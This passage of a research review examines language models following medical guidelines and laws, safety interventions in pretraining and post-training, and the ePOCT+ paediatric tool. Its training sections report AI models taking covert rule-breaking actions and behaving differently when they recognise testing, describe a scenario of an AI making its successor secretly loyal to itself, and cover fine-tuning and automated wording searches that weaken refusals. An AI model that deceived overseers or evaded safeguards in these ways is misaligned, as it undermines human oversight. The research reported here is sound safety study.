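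*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports experiments in which lay people could tell a model's legal advice from a lawyer's and still favoured the model's. A panel of attorneys would probably not predict or welcome that result. In *Towards Human-Centred Standards for Legal Help AI*, Hagan (2024) asked community members how they would use AI for legal problems and which risks worried them, to balance what attorneys, court officials and regulators assert on their behalf. In *Case Repositories*, the public helps rate replies, but only after experts have chosen which features matter. In medicine, P&P Care, an assistant built on a language model, was designed with community members as well as professionals.

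Users' preferences are not enough by themselves, because people often can't tell when advice is bad. A crash victim who mentions only a broken arm may be satisfied with a chatbot that deals with the arm, but an attorney would know to ask about headaches. A rule for when to refer someone to a lawyer needs the client's knowledge as well as the attorney's, because the client knows whether any lawyer nearby will take the case.

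## Tests of whether language models follow the guidelines and laws they are given

The quickest way to apply a trusted rule with a language model is to paste its text into the model's input or have a retrieval system fetch it. Tests of whether this works range from questions about a single cancer guideline to software that picks photographs for a T-shirt. Supplying the text clearly helps a model report what a rule says, but models are much less reliable at applying a rule to a patient when they have to ask for the patient's details.

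### Recognising a recommendation and acting on it

Pretraining data includes many guidelines, so models can first be tested without being given the text. For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) built such a test, CPGBench, from 3,418 guidelines. They extracted 32,155 recommendations and had a language model write a conversation around each one. In one task, the model under test reads a conversation that applies the recommendation, and must identify the recommendation and name the guideline it came from. In the other, the researchers remove the recommended reply and the model must write its own.

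The eight models recognised between 71% and 90% of the recommendations but acted on only 22% to 63% of them. GPT-5 acted on the most but named the right guideline 30% of the time, and the other models did so less than half as often. Doctors can't easily check whether advice is current if they don't know which guideline it came from.

The gap between recognising and acting is probably smaller than it looks. Recognition is easier because the answer is already in the conversation, and a model's reply might be sensible but deal with a different problem first. Even so, Llama 3 8B, a small model, recognised as many recommendations as GPT-5 (79%), so the two would have scored about the same on a quiz of guideline content, but it acted on only a third as many.

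### Supplying the text

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval on a 156-page German guideline for oral cancer. The software split the guideline into short passages and added the five most relevant ones to the model's input. Five models answered 50 questions with and without these passages. The retrieved passages included the one with the answer about 92% of the time.

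With the guideline, the share of answers containing a hallucination, meaning invented or false content, fell from 42% to 4%. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale, but most of the gain came from the weaker models. GPT-5's accuracy score rose by only 0.3, which could be chance, while its hallucination rate fell from 28% to 4%. Because each model served as its own comparison, this is good evidence that a retrofit can work.

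The exact percentages are less certain. Three surgeons were supposed to rate the answers without knowing which had used retrieval, but they guessed which ones had 98.5% of the time. Their average accuracy rating for one retrieval system rose from 3.80 in an earlier round to 4.78 in a later one, which is consistent with their expecting retrieval to do better. Vollmer and colleagues therefore relied more on the software's logs and on ratings by another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, which wasn't told which answers had used retrieval. Claude's ratings produced the figures above, but they had been checked against those of the same surgeons. In the first round, the surgeons found hallucinations in 1.3% of the answers from one model, Mistral Small, while Claude's ratings later put the figure at 36%.

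The questions were also mostly about what the guideline says. Only 11 of the 50 asked for a clinical decision or described a patient.

Legal research companies had tried the same remedy earlier. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues asked research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters about 200 questions (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). The tools searched the companies' own legal databases but still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. This count included answers that cited a real source for a claim the source didn't support, an error that retrieval alone cannot prevent.

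More recent results are better, though not strictly comparable. In a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), law students who used a retrieval-based tool, Vincent AI, produced about as many hallucinations as students working without AI. The students could correct the tool's mistakes before handing in their work, so the trial measured the student and the tool together, and a careless user might do worse. Courts have continued to receive false citations.

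### Following a guideline step by step

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, went beyond looking things up. Their test, MEGA-CDP, measures whether a model reaches the right conclusion and whether it gets there by the route the guideline sets out. They collected 2,274 guidelines in English and Chinese and used GPT-5.2 to turn them into cases:

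1. GPT-5.2 rewrites the guideline as a tree of yes/no questions. Each question covers one fact about the patient, and each branch ends in a conclusion. The model must quote the guideline sentences behind every step.
2. The researchers list every route from the first question to a conclusion, which gives 42,353 routes. The typical route has six questions and the longest has 62.
3. GPT-5.2 writes a patient case for each route, using only the facts on that route. If the route requires 50 or more breaths a minute, the case might give 54.

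Sixteen models then took two versions of the test, using 7,458 of the cases. In the single-turn version, the model gets the guideline and the whole case, then writes out its steps and conclusion. In the multi-turn version, it gets only the guideline and the purpose of the consultation, and must ask for the facts one question at a time. Another model plays the patient and answers only "yes" or "no".

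| Model | Correct conclusion, whole case supplied | Correct conclusion, model asks | Distance from the guideline's route, whole case | Distance from the guideline's route, model asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 76% | 27% | 41% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 45% | 32% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 29% | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 28% | 67% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B (medical) | 68% | 17% | 34% | 70% |
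| Baichuan-M3-235B (medical) | 67% | 35% | 42% | 68% |

The best accuracy was about 76% when a model was given the whole case and about 45% when it had to ask questions. Across all sixteen models, accuracy fell by an average of 41 percentage points.

A likely reason is that the written case contains all the relevant facts and no others, so the model can tell from them which part of the guideline to use. A model that has to ask for the facts doesn't have that help.

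Some of the fall comes from the test itself. GPT-5.4 failed to complete about a quarter of its conversations in the required format. But Qwen3-235B completed 95% of its conversations and still reached the right conclusion in only 27% of cases. The simulated patient also has to make up an answer when the case doesn't cover a question, so a reasonable question off the expected route could produce an invented symptom and lead the model to a different conclusion.

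The specialised medical models did not consistently do better. Baichuan-M3 is Qwen3-235B with further training in clinical decision-making, so comparing the two gives a rough before-and-after test of that training. Baichuan-M3 scored nine points lower than Qwen3-235B when given the whole case and eight points higher when it had to ask questions. This doesn't settle whether training on guidelines works, because Baichuan's developers were not training it for this task.

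### Measuring the distance from the route

To compare a model's route with the guideline's, Chen and colleagues have GPT-5.4 Mini rate how well each reference step matches each of the model's steps, from 1 to 5. They convert the ratings into distances between 0 and 1. A method called dynamic time warping then finds the cheapest way to pair up the two sequences without going backwards in either. One step can pair with several, which lets the method compare routes of different lengths. The final score is the average distance over the pairs:

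$$\text{PCC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{i_k,j_k}$$

PCC stands for pathway consistency cost, which is zero for a perfect match. *K* is the number of pairs, and *D* is the distance between the two steps in a pair.

Suppose a simplified guideline for a coughing child lists questions about danger signs, wheezing and fast breathing, in that order. A model's questions cover the same three topics but start with fast breathing. In this example, a rating of 5 becomes a distance of 0, a rating of 1 becomes a distance of 1, and any two different questions get a rating of 1.

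| | Model's 1st question: fast breathing | Model's 2nd question: danger signs | Model's 3rd question: wheezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1: danger signs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reference 2: wheezing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference 3: fast breathing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The path must run from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving right, down or diagonally. The straight diagonal adds up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Another path has a lower total: it starts at the top left (1), moves right to match danger signs (0), moves diagonally to match wheezing (0), and moves down to the corner (1). This path totals 2 over four pairs, so the PCC is 50%, although the model produced all the right questions.

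If the model asks about danger signs and fast breathing in the right order but never asks about wheezing, the unmatched wheezing step has to pair with one of its neighbours at a distance of 1. The total distance is 1 over three pairs, so the PCC is 33%.

The PCC measures how closely a model follows the reference route, though some departures are far more dangerous than others. It ranks leaving out the question about wheezing above asking every question in the wrong order. A nurse would probably disagree, because under WHO's manual a wheezing child needs a drug to open the airways before anyone classifies the illness. Two human reviewers agreed with the PCC's rankings 90% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other, but they were also judging closeness to the reference.

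A model can also follow the guidelines closely and still reach the wrong conclusion. GPT-5.4 followed the guidelines most closely when it had the whole case, but it reached fewer correct conclusions than most of the other models.

### Messages from real patients

Cases written for a test are tidier than the messages patients send. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 real text messages from people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians read each message and judged that 165 described a hazard, such as a mental health crisis or a child's overdose.

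The researchers tested 13 tools, including three recent language models instructed to put safety first, and hundreds of combinations of them. They had decided beforehand that a tool working without a physician would need at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. No tool or combination reached both. GPT-5.5 had the highest sensitivity of the language models, but it found only 53 of the 165 hazards.

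Retrieval in this study gave the models eight similar past messages that physicians had labelled, so the study tested the use of examples rather than a written guideline. The researchers also ran the models on 41 cases that physicians scripted. The table gives the share of hazards each model found.

| Model | Scripted cases, without retrieval | Scripted cases, with retrieval | Real messages, without retrieval | Real messages, with retrieval |
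|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% | 100% | 30% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 100% | 32% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 74% | 2% | 2% |

A team that tested only on the scripted cases would have added retrieval and produced software that missed more hazards in real messages. The scripted set has only 27 hazards, but the difference between scripted and real messages is far too large to be explained by the small sample. Basu and colleagues suggest that the software retrieved less useful examples for real messages because of their slang and informal wording.

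Two arrangements did find enough hazards, provided that clinicians read everything the software flagged. In one, a simple statistical model based on word frequencies flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages and caught about 85% of the hazards. Flagging 729 at random would have caught about 73%, so the software saved clinicians less work than one might expect from the 85% figure. Each tool also received only a single message and couldn't ask questions, whereas a nurse with doubts would phone the patient.

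Van Kruijsdijk, Pieters and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology*, reviewed studies of language models and guidelines and found none that tested whether a model given the guideline does better than traditional encoded rules. Basu and colleagues included some handwritten keyword rules, which caught 10 of the 165 hazards, but keyword rules are a poor substitute for a properly encoded guideline.

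### Choosing which law to follow

A clinic usually knows which guideline it wants a model to follow, but someone first has to work out which laws a model should follow. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose designing AI systems to obey the laws that would bind a person doing the same thing, even where those laws don't formally apply to software. Their main argument is that laws have more legitimacy because democratic legislatures make them in public, while the companies that build models mostly write the models' rules themselves. They present legal compliance as a minimum, alongside other safety work.

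The proposal leaves designers with several choices, including which jurisdiction's law the system should follow. Suppose a landlord in Ohio uses an AI system to send an eviction notice for a flat in Kentucky. A Californian company built the system, and it runs on servers in Virginia. Kolt and colleagues suggest that the choice of law could depend on the location of the user, the developer, the servers or the people affected. A property lawyer would start with Kentucky law because the flat is there, but another state's law might apply to the tenant's personal data. The system would need to know where everyone is and consult an up-to-date copy of the right state's law.

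Designers also have to choose which areas of law to include, such as contract law or criminal law, and how certain they need to be that the system will comply. They could seek a formal guarantee that it will never break a given rule, or settle for a stated probability of compliance.

When the law is unclear, Kolt and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods judges use, without choosing between them. A textualist goes by the ordinary meaning of the words, and a purposivist asks what the rule is for. The two could disagree about whether Hart's rule against vehicles in the park bans a child's electric car, which may count as a vehicle in ordinary speech but would hardly disturb the peace. Another option comes from the law on people who act for others, which sometimes requires them to ask for further instructions. For a medical or legal product, asking seems the safest default, as long as the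 system doesn't ask so often that people approve everything without reading it.

### Whether AI agents obey the law

The proposal matters most for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to carry out tasks. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical start-up founder who leaves market research, product design and investor forecasts to agents. The agents could break a website's terms of use, infringe a patent or mislead investors without being asked to.

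*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents follow EU law when they carry out harmless requests. It uses 600 requests, expanded from an original 60, in areas such as data protection, copyright and consumer protection. An agent could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully. A program checked the agent's action against a list based on the legislation, so no model had to judge the result. The seven models tested acted lawfully in only 38% to 55% of the trials.

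The researchers then put the relevant legal articles into the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and told it to comply, which made a negligible difference. This is the most direct test here of whether supplying a law is enough, but the evidence is limited. They tried it on only this model, and in the worst category they had to discard about 70% of the trials because the model never used the tool that the test was checking.

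An explicit reminder did help in a later test, *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), which had 11 models choose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. The researchers paired free photographs from the US National Park Service with similar-looking commercial ones, which the models could tell apart only by opening each file's copyright notice. Every task had a lawful solution. With neutral instructions, the models chose commercial pictures about as often as people without legal training did. Telling the models to respect copyright reduced violations, but people given the same instruction did substantially better. When the instructions dismissed copyright concerns, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, broke the rules much more often than proprietary ones.

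This test is much like the kidney-dose problem because the law is simple and the hard part is checking a fact about each picture. Rather than write a better reminder, a company could more easily give the agent only pictures that the company has the right to use. Even an agent that followed instructions badly would then have no infringing pictures to use.

Checking only an agent's final result can miss violations along the way. For example, an agent might write a lawful letter after opening patient files without authorization. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces MAC-Bench, a test that examines the whole record of an agent's steps in tasks where following the rules makes the job harder to finish. The tasks are based on regulations such as the EU's data protection law.

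### Tests that models wrote and marked

In several of these studies, a language model wrote the cases, and in most of them a language model marked the answers. This let Chen and colleagues produce 42,353 cases, but if GPT-5.2 misread a guideline, a model that read it correctly would lose marks. They checked a sample from 500 guidelines and found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the routes and 1% of the cases, although a model did part of the checking.

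A model acting as judge might also favour answers that resemble its own. GPT-5.4 had the best route score in the single-turn test, with a judge from the same company. It still came first when the researchers used a judge from Alibaba, and when they used a measure that only compares wording, so a biased judge probably doesn't explain its lead. Its score did vary, though, with a distance from the route of 28% with one judge and 18% with the other. CPGBench's developers had 56 clinicians check their work, and the clinicians' agreement with the model judge ranged from fairly good to very good. HealthBench goes further by using scoring criteria that physicians wrote.

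The models tested are also out of date. CPGBench covers models up to August 2025 and Copyright-Bench up to December 2025, and none of the studies includes models available in December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models would surely do better on some of these tests, particularly where the problem was a badly formatted conversation, so 45% should not be taken as the limit of what AI can do. But the Medicaid study used some of the newest models tested in these studies, and they missed most of the hazards in real messages. Better scores on cases written for a test would not be enough to show that newer models catch these hazards.

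### When the guideline is wrong for the patient

MEGA-CDP counts the guideline's answer as correct, tells models to use only the guideline, and gives no credit for a well-reasoned exception. That makes sense for testing whether models follow guidelines, but a patient may need care that departs from them.

Each case comes from one guideline, so the test includes no patient like Boyd's hypothetical 79-year-old with five diseases. The yes/no format also removes distinctions such as KDIGO's between recommending and suggesting. The instructions for building the trees are to make vague conditions explicit wherever the guideline's text allows it.

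Some decisions also depend on what the patient wants. Two people with equally severe kidney failure can reasonably make different choices about dialysis, depending on how they feel about spending several days a week in treatment. Van Kruijsdijk and colleagues warn that the trade-offs in guidelines are hard to fit into brief prompts, and want people to oversee AI most closely where decisions are complex or depend on preferences.

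A guideline can also be out of date. Vollmer and colleagues used the March 2021 version of the oral cancer guideline as their answer key. If the advice has changed since then, a model that accurately quoted the old version would still have scored full marks.

Even when a guideline is current, the result of applying it depends on the facts someone enters. A model that followed the protocol exactly would approve the full dose based on the October patient's old kidney test. A doctor who asked how old the test was and then withheld the drug would lose marks for both the extra question and the decision.

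## Experiments on adding safety early or late in training

Giving a finished model a guideline to read is a very late safety measure. To test whether an earlier one would work better, researchers have to train several nearly identical models that differ only in what safety material they get or when they get it. This is expensive, so few groups have done it, and they have used small models. Most of the experiments also concern general harms, such as helping with a crime or deceiving people, rather than medical or legal rules.

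A safety measure can enter at five points:

1. the choice of pretraining data, by leaving documents out, rewriting them or adding new ones
2. pretraining itself, for example by labelling harmful passages or changing when the model sees them
3. post-training, through example answers or rewards
4. instructions at use, including any text that retrieval supplies
5. a separate filter that checks what goes into the model or what comes out

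A hospital that buys a model usually controls only the last two. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommend more research on moving safety work earlier, which security engineers call "shifting left". But they also want several layers of defence, so that safety never depends on one.

### Rewriting harmful text before training

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it learns. They first scored web text for harm. They kept the harmless text and had a language model rewrite mildly harmful text to explain its dangers. They turned the worst material into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and essays on why such requests are wrong. They also put a warning tag inside harmful passages so that, when the finished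 model writes, software can discard the continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

The comparison model had the same design but learned from raw web text. Both models then went through post-training that included standard safety examples. Before post-training, the comparison model complied with 44% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained model with 11%. Afterwards, both figures were close to zero, so a buyer testing the models then would have seen little difference.

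The difference came back after fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a narrow set of examples. Although the examples were harmless school maths problems, the comparison model now complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the other model with 8.4%. A hospital that fine-tunes a purchased model on its own discharge letters could weaken the model's safety training in the same way.

The researchers also built up the measures one at a time:

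| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with after maths training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Harmless text only | 43.8% |
| Harmless and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral essays | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | 8.4% |

Removing the harmful text and doing nothing else made the model less safe, probably because it had never learned to recognise a harmful request. The model averaged 42.8% on nine tests of ordinary ability when trained on raw text, and 42.9% when trained on the rewritten text, refusals and essays.

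One comparison comes close to testing the same measure, warning tags, early and late in training. After the maths training, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests when the tags were added only in post-training, compared with about 8% when they were there from the start. But the model with early tags was also trained on the rewritten text, refusals and essays, which had brought the figure down to 20% without any tags. The effect of timing alone is therefore probably smaller than the difference between 30% and 8%.

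### Changing the starting point

Several of the same researchers then tested timing directly. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) again used a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They introduced the same safety measures at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or not at all. Until the measures were introduced, each model saw only harmless text.

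When the models wrote in the ordinary way, those that started safety training 20% or 60% of the way through were usually the safest, and the 20% start did best after the maths training. Starting at the beginning worked best when software used the warning tags to steer the model, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tags meant. Even then, the models that started at 20% or 60% held up better against automated searches for wording that would defeat their refusals.

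A later start also meant less safety material in total, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of timing and amount. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make the models safer. The results are good evidence against "the earlier the better", but all the starting points were within pretraining, so they don't show how well the same material would work if it were added only in post-training.

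### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing text can work well when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents on areas of biology that could help someone cause harm, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They compared these models with an unfiltered model, and with versions of the unfiltered model that had safeguards added in post-training.

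Filtering and the post-training safeguards suppressed the dangerous knowledge about equally well at first, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated ability in the filtered models. When they tried to train the knowledge back in, the filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot stop people from altering copies they have downloaded.

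The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in their input, so a retrieval system could supply what the filter had removed. Some post-training safeguards helped with this, which is a good reason to combine them with filtering. However, no defence in the study held up when a model was both trained further and given the information in its input.

Few medical requirements call for keeping knowledge out of an AI system. Software that advises on kidney doses must be able to identify toxic doses, and a legal assistant must be able to recognize fraud to warn a client about it.

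### Adding examples of good behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added text to the pretraining data instead of removing it. About 1% of the data consisted of invented articles, papers and stories in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well. They then gave their 6.9-billion-parameter models thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them harmful. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current system's goals.

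| Pretraining text | Harmful option chosen, before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

The researchers wrote the added documents to match these scenarios, which makes the 9% less impressive. But the rate also fell on scenarios with no matching documents, from 40% to 6%.

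The advantage survived post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful option 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples 9%. However, the safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as toxic content, while the scenarios tested deception and seeking power. Post-training aimed at those problems might have closed much of the gap. Not all effects of early training lasted. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the harmful option less often than the ordinary model.

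The good examples still worked when they came late in pretraining. Tice and colleagues added them to another model only at the very end, using less than a tenth as many. After post-training, this model chose the harmful option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen them throughout. Adding them late also reduced general ability less. The average score on seven standard tests was 49% for the ordinary model, 47% with late examples and 45% with examples throughout. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by adding examples to a model it had already pretrained.

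### Teaching a written policy in post-training

Some of the best evidence for late measures comes from OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). It teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers:

1. The model answers sample requests with the relevant policy in its input, and reasons about how the policy applies.
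2. Another model, which can also see the policy, selects the good answers.
3. The developers train the model on those answers with the policy removed from the input, so that it learns to recall the policy.
4. In a further round of training, the model earns rewards for answers that follow the policy.

OpenAI's o1 models, which learned this way, were better than the earlier GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests without turning away harmless ones. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research used the method to discourage covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests that differed from the training, the o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of the improvement came from the models becoming more likely to recognise that someone was testing them.

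These results show that post-training can greatly change a commercial model's behaviour, but not that it does so better than pretraining, because neither study taught the same policy during pretraining for comparison. Tice and colleagues did not include deliberative alignment in their experiments, so none of these studies directly compares the strongest early and late measures.

### A medical filter that learns to apply rules

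LingSante MedGuard is the closest of these systems to medical practice. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a guardrail, a separate model that reads a medical AI's answer, labels it safe or unsafe and gives a reason. It is therefore a retrofit to the system it checks. Its developers also started from finished open-weight models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

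MedGuard learned from several specialist models, one of which handles rules. That specialist trained in three stages:

1. It continued pretraining on medical literature, clinical guidelines and safety protocols.
2. It learned from pairs of safe and unsafe answers.
3. It practised with explicit rules that medical experts had developed. It had to pick the rule that an unsafe answer broke, or judge a case against a given rule, and it earned rewards for correct choices and sound explanations.

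The table shows the specialist's average F1, a score out of 100 that balances sensitivity against positive predictive value. The second number in each cell is the score when the model had the relevant rule in its input.

| Model size | Original model, without / with rule | After learning from safe and unsafe answers | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 79.9 / 79.5 | 85.0 / 84.3 | 88.4 / 90.4 |
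| 9 billion | 79.4 / 78.1 | 87.3 / 87.0 | 86.6 / 90.2 |
| 27 billion | 84.0 / 85.2 | 89.3 / 90.5 | 90.9 / 92.1 |

Models at the two smaller sizes did slightly worse when given the rule until they had practised applying rules. The last training stage slightly lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's score without a rule but raised its score with one by more than three points. The model seems to have learned how to use a rule, not just which answers are usually safe.

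The specialist could also apply rules from areas it hadn't been trained on. Li and colleagues trained versions on two of three areas (medical safety, compliance and ethics), then tested them on the third. The smallest model beat its original version by 4.7 to 8.8 points, and the largest by 0.6 to 5.6. Some of this gain may have come from learning the format of the task, since the original models had no such training.

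The main results don't include a model that skipped only the guideline stage. The closest test stopped training after that stage, when the average score had risen by 1.5 to 5.6 points, but scores for the safety of medical procedures had fallen at two of the three model sizes. As with Baichuan-M3's mixed results on guideline pathways, more medical training did not improve every skill. In a separate test on the smallest combined model, removing the rule specialist's training data lowered the overall score from 81.7 to 80.5, so rule training made a modest contribution.

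The finished 27-billion-parameter MedGuard filter averaged 87.4 on its developers' own benchmark, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 84.8. But it scored only 59 on drug interactions and 63 on drugs unsuitable for a patient's condition, and guessing would score about 50 on either. A hospital would do better to look up known interactions in a maintained table. The developers report using MedGuard in some real medical settings, but they give no results for patients.

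### From small models to large ones

The pretraining experiments used models far smaller than those in current products. Tice and colleagues say their models are often comparable to Llama 2, a 2023 model, and too weak for realistic tasks that involve tools or long documents. They couldn't afford to repeat each training run, so a gap as small as the one between 13.2% and 15.2% could be due to chance.

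Model size could change the results in either direction. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that larger models hold on more strongly to what they learned in pretraining, which would favour early measures. But leading developers do much more post-training than these experiments included, and it might overwhelm the effect of a small share of pretraining text. MedGuard's gains on unfamiliar rules were also smaller at the largest size, so a benefit may not grow with the model.

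Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training. Of the findings from the small models, this one is the most likely to apply to other models. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that it also happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model. The percentages measured in the small models are much less likely to apply elsewhere.

### Which rules to train in

Early training looks most useful for requirements that rarely change and must survive later changes to the model, such as refusing to help a user poison someone or not deceiving patients. Even for these, the timing experiments support including the material somewhere in pretraining rather than insisting on the very beginning, and a developer would still want post-training and a filter.

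Drug doses, notice periods and local protocols belong in a layer that people can update without pretraining the model again. One pretraining run for Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, and no one would repeat that each time a medical body revised a threshold.

MedGuard suggests a way to combine the two, in which developers train the skill of applying rules and users supply the current ones. But a model may also have learned the old rule. MedGuard's specialist model was trained on guidelines in its first stage, and some of them will go out of date. The tests used rules from unfamiliar areas and did not include revisions that contradicted what the model had learned, so a hospital would need to test such revisions before relying on the filter after an update. Li and colleagues warn that outdated sources and changed requirements can affect the filter's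 judgments, and they want users to maintain its rules and send cases outside its scope to a person.

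## Clinic trials of ePOCT+, a children's tool built from guidelines and tests

ePOCT+ is a simpler kind of medical software than MedGuard, but researchers do have results for patients, from more than 100,000 clinic visits. It is a tablet app for the nurses and other non-doctors who treat most sick children in small Tanzanian and Rwandan clinics. It uses fixed decision trees rather than a trained model. The clinician enters the child's symptoms, and the app shows which tests to do and suggests a diagnosis and treatment. It is mainly meant to reduce unnecessary antibiotics, which help resistant bacteria spread.

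The ePOCT+ developers practised full system co-design. The hardware consists of a pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen through the skin, and quick blood tests. The data include studies of which illnesses local children have. The algorithm comes from guidelines and earlier trials. For the operating environment, the team planned training, mentoring, and software that works offline.

### Choosing illnesses, signs and thresholds

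*ePOCT+ and the medAL-suite* (Tan, Cobuccio and colleagues, 2023) describes the design process. The team's earlier tools covered children from 2 months to 5 years old, and clinicians had complained that such tools often didn't cover the illness they were treating. The team extended the new tool to younger babies and, in some countries, to children up to 15, so that clinicians wouldn't have to change tools between patients. It chose new illnesses by how common and how dangerous they were, and whether a small clinic could manage them. For the Tanzanian version, it added injuries, urinary infections and abdominal pain.

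After surveying 30 Tanzanian health workers and watching consultations, the team also dropped several signs that staff could not assess reliably, including pain scores, a weak and fast pulse, and capillary refill time (how quickly colour returns to skin after someone presses it). Dropping capillary refill time was a difficult choice because it predicts severe illness well. But a rule that uses it relies on the domain assumption that a busy nurse will measure it correctly, and the survey suggested that this assumption was wrong.

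One of the blood tests measures C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation that tends to be higher in bacterial infections than in viral ones. Somebody had to decide how high a result should be before a child gets an antibiotic. The team reasoned from Bayes' theorem, which in its simplest form is:

$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before the test} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

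The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a result is in children who need an antibiotic than in children who don't. If one feverish child in 20 needs one, the odds are 1 to 19, and a result must have a likelihood ratio of 19 to make the odds even. If the child has another condition that raises the chance to one in five, the odds are 1 to 4, and a ratio of 4 is enough. ePOCT+ therefore uses a lower CRP threshold for children with certain other illnesses. It checks for severe illness first, because missing a severe case is the worse mistake, and uses the stricter tests only on the remaining children.

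The choice of threshold greatly affects how many children test above it. The tool's predecessor, e-POCT, used 80 milligrams per litre, and 19 of the 823 children tested in its trial reached that level. At 10 milligrams, a cut-off that researchers in Vietnam had used to rule out bacterial infection, 301 of them would have been above the threshold.

### Experts, editing software and field tests

Thirteen clinicians from six institutions reviewed the first version. In each country, a panel that usually included health ministry representatives then reviewed the local version. In Tanzania and Rwanda, panel members gave their opinions on a branch one by one, discussed it, and decided by majority vote. Hearing everyone before the discussion may have prevented some of the easy agreement seen in PolicyPad's groups.

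The team also built software called the medAL-suite. Clinicians create and edit the decision trees by dragging boxes on a screen, and the suite turns the trees into a working app. This merges the second and third of WHO's SMART levels, so no programmer has to interpret what the clinicians meant.

The team found more problems when it tried the app with over 200 patients in 20 clinics. During one consultation, somebody rushed in a child who was having convulsions. The clinician put the tablet aside and gave the wrong class and dose of antibiotic. The team added an emergency button that works from any screen. Some clinics had run out of the recommended drugs, so the app now offers alternatives for most conditions.

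Staff also skipped measurements on busy days, including breathing rates, and the app would not continue without them. The team let clinicians enter estimates, with a warning, because staff would probably have invented numbers to fill a compulsory field. The app therefore sometimes applies WHO's breathing rule to an estimate, but it records that the number was estimated, and a mentor can raise it with the clinician later.

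These fixes came after the expert reviews. ePOCT+ also drew on data from trials of two earlier tools, so much of what its designers knew at the start came from watching finished software in use.

### The 2017 trial of e-POCT

The two earlier tools were ALMANACH and e-POCT. ALMANACH used a revised version of WHO's childhood guideline and relied mostly on symptoms and signs. e-POCT started from the same guideline but added an oximeter and tests for haemoglobin (to find anaemia), blood sugar, CRP and procalcitonin, another marker of bacterial infection. In *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* (2017), Keitel, Kagoro and colleagues randomly assigned 3,192 feverish children under five in Dar es Salaam to one tool or the other. The clinicians swapped tools every two weeks. Both tools ran on tablets, so the tablet itself can't explain the results.

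| | e-POCT | ALMANACH | Routine care (not randomised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic at first visit | 11.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Clinical failure within a week | 2.3% | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| Sent to hospital at first visit | 6.6% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Later hospital admission, or death, within 30 days | 0.6% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

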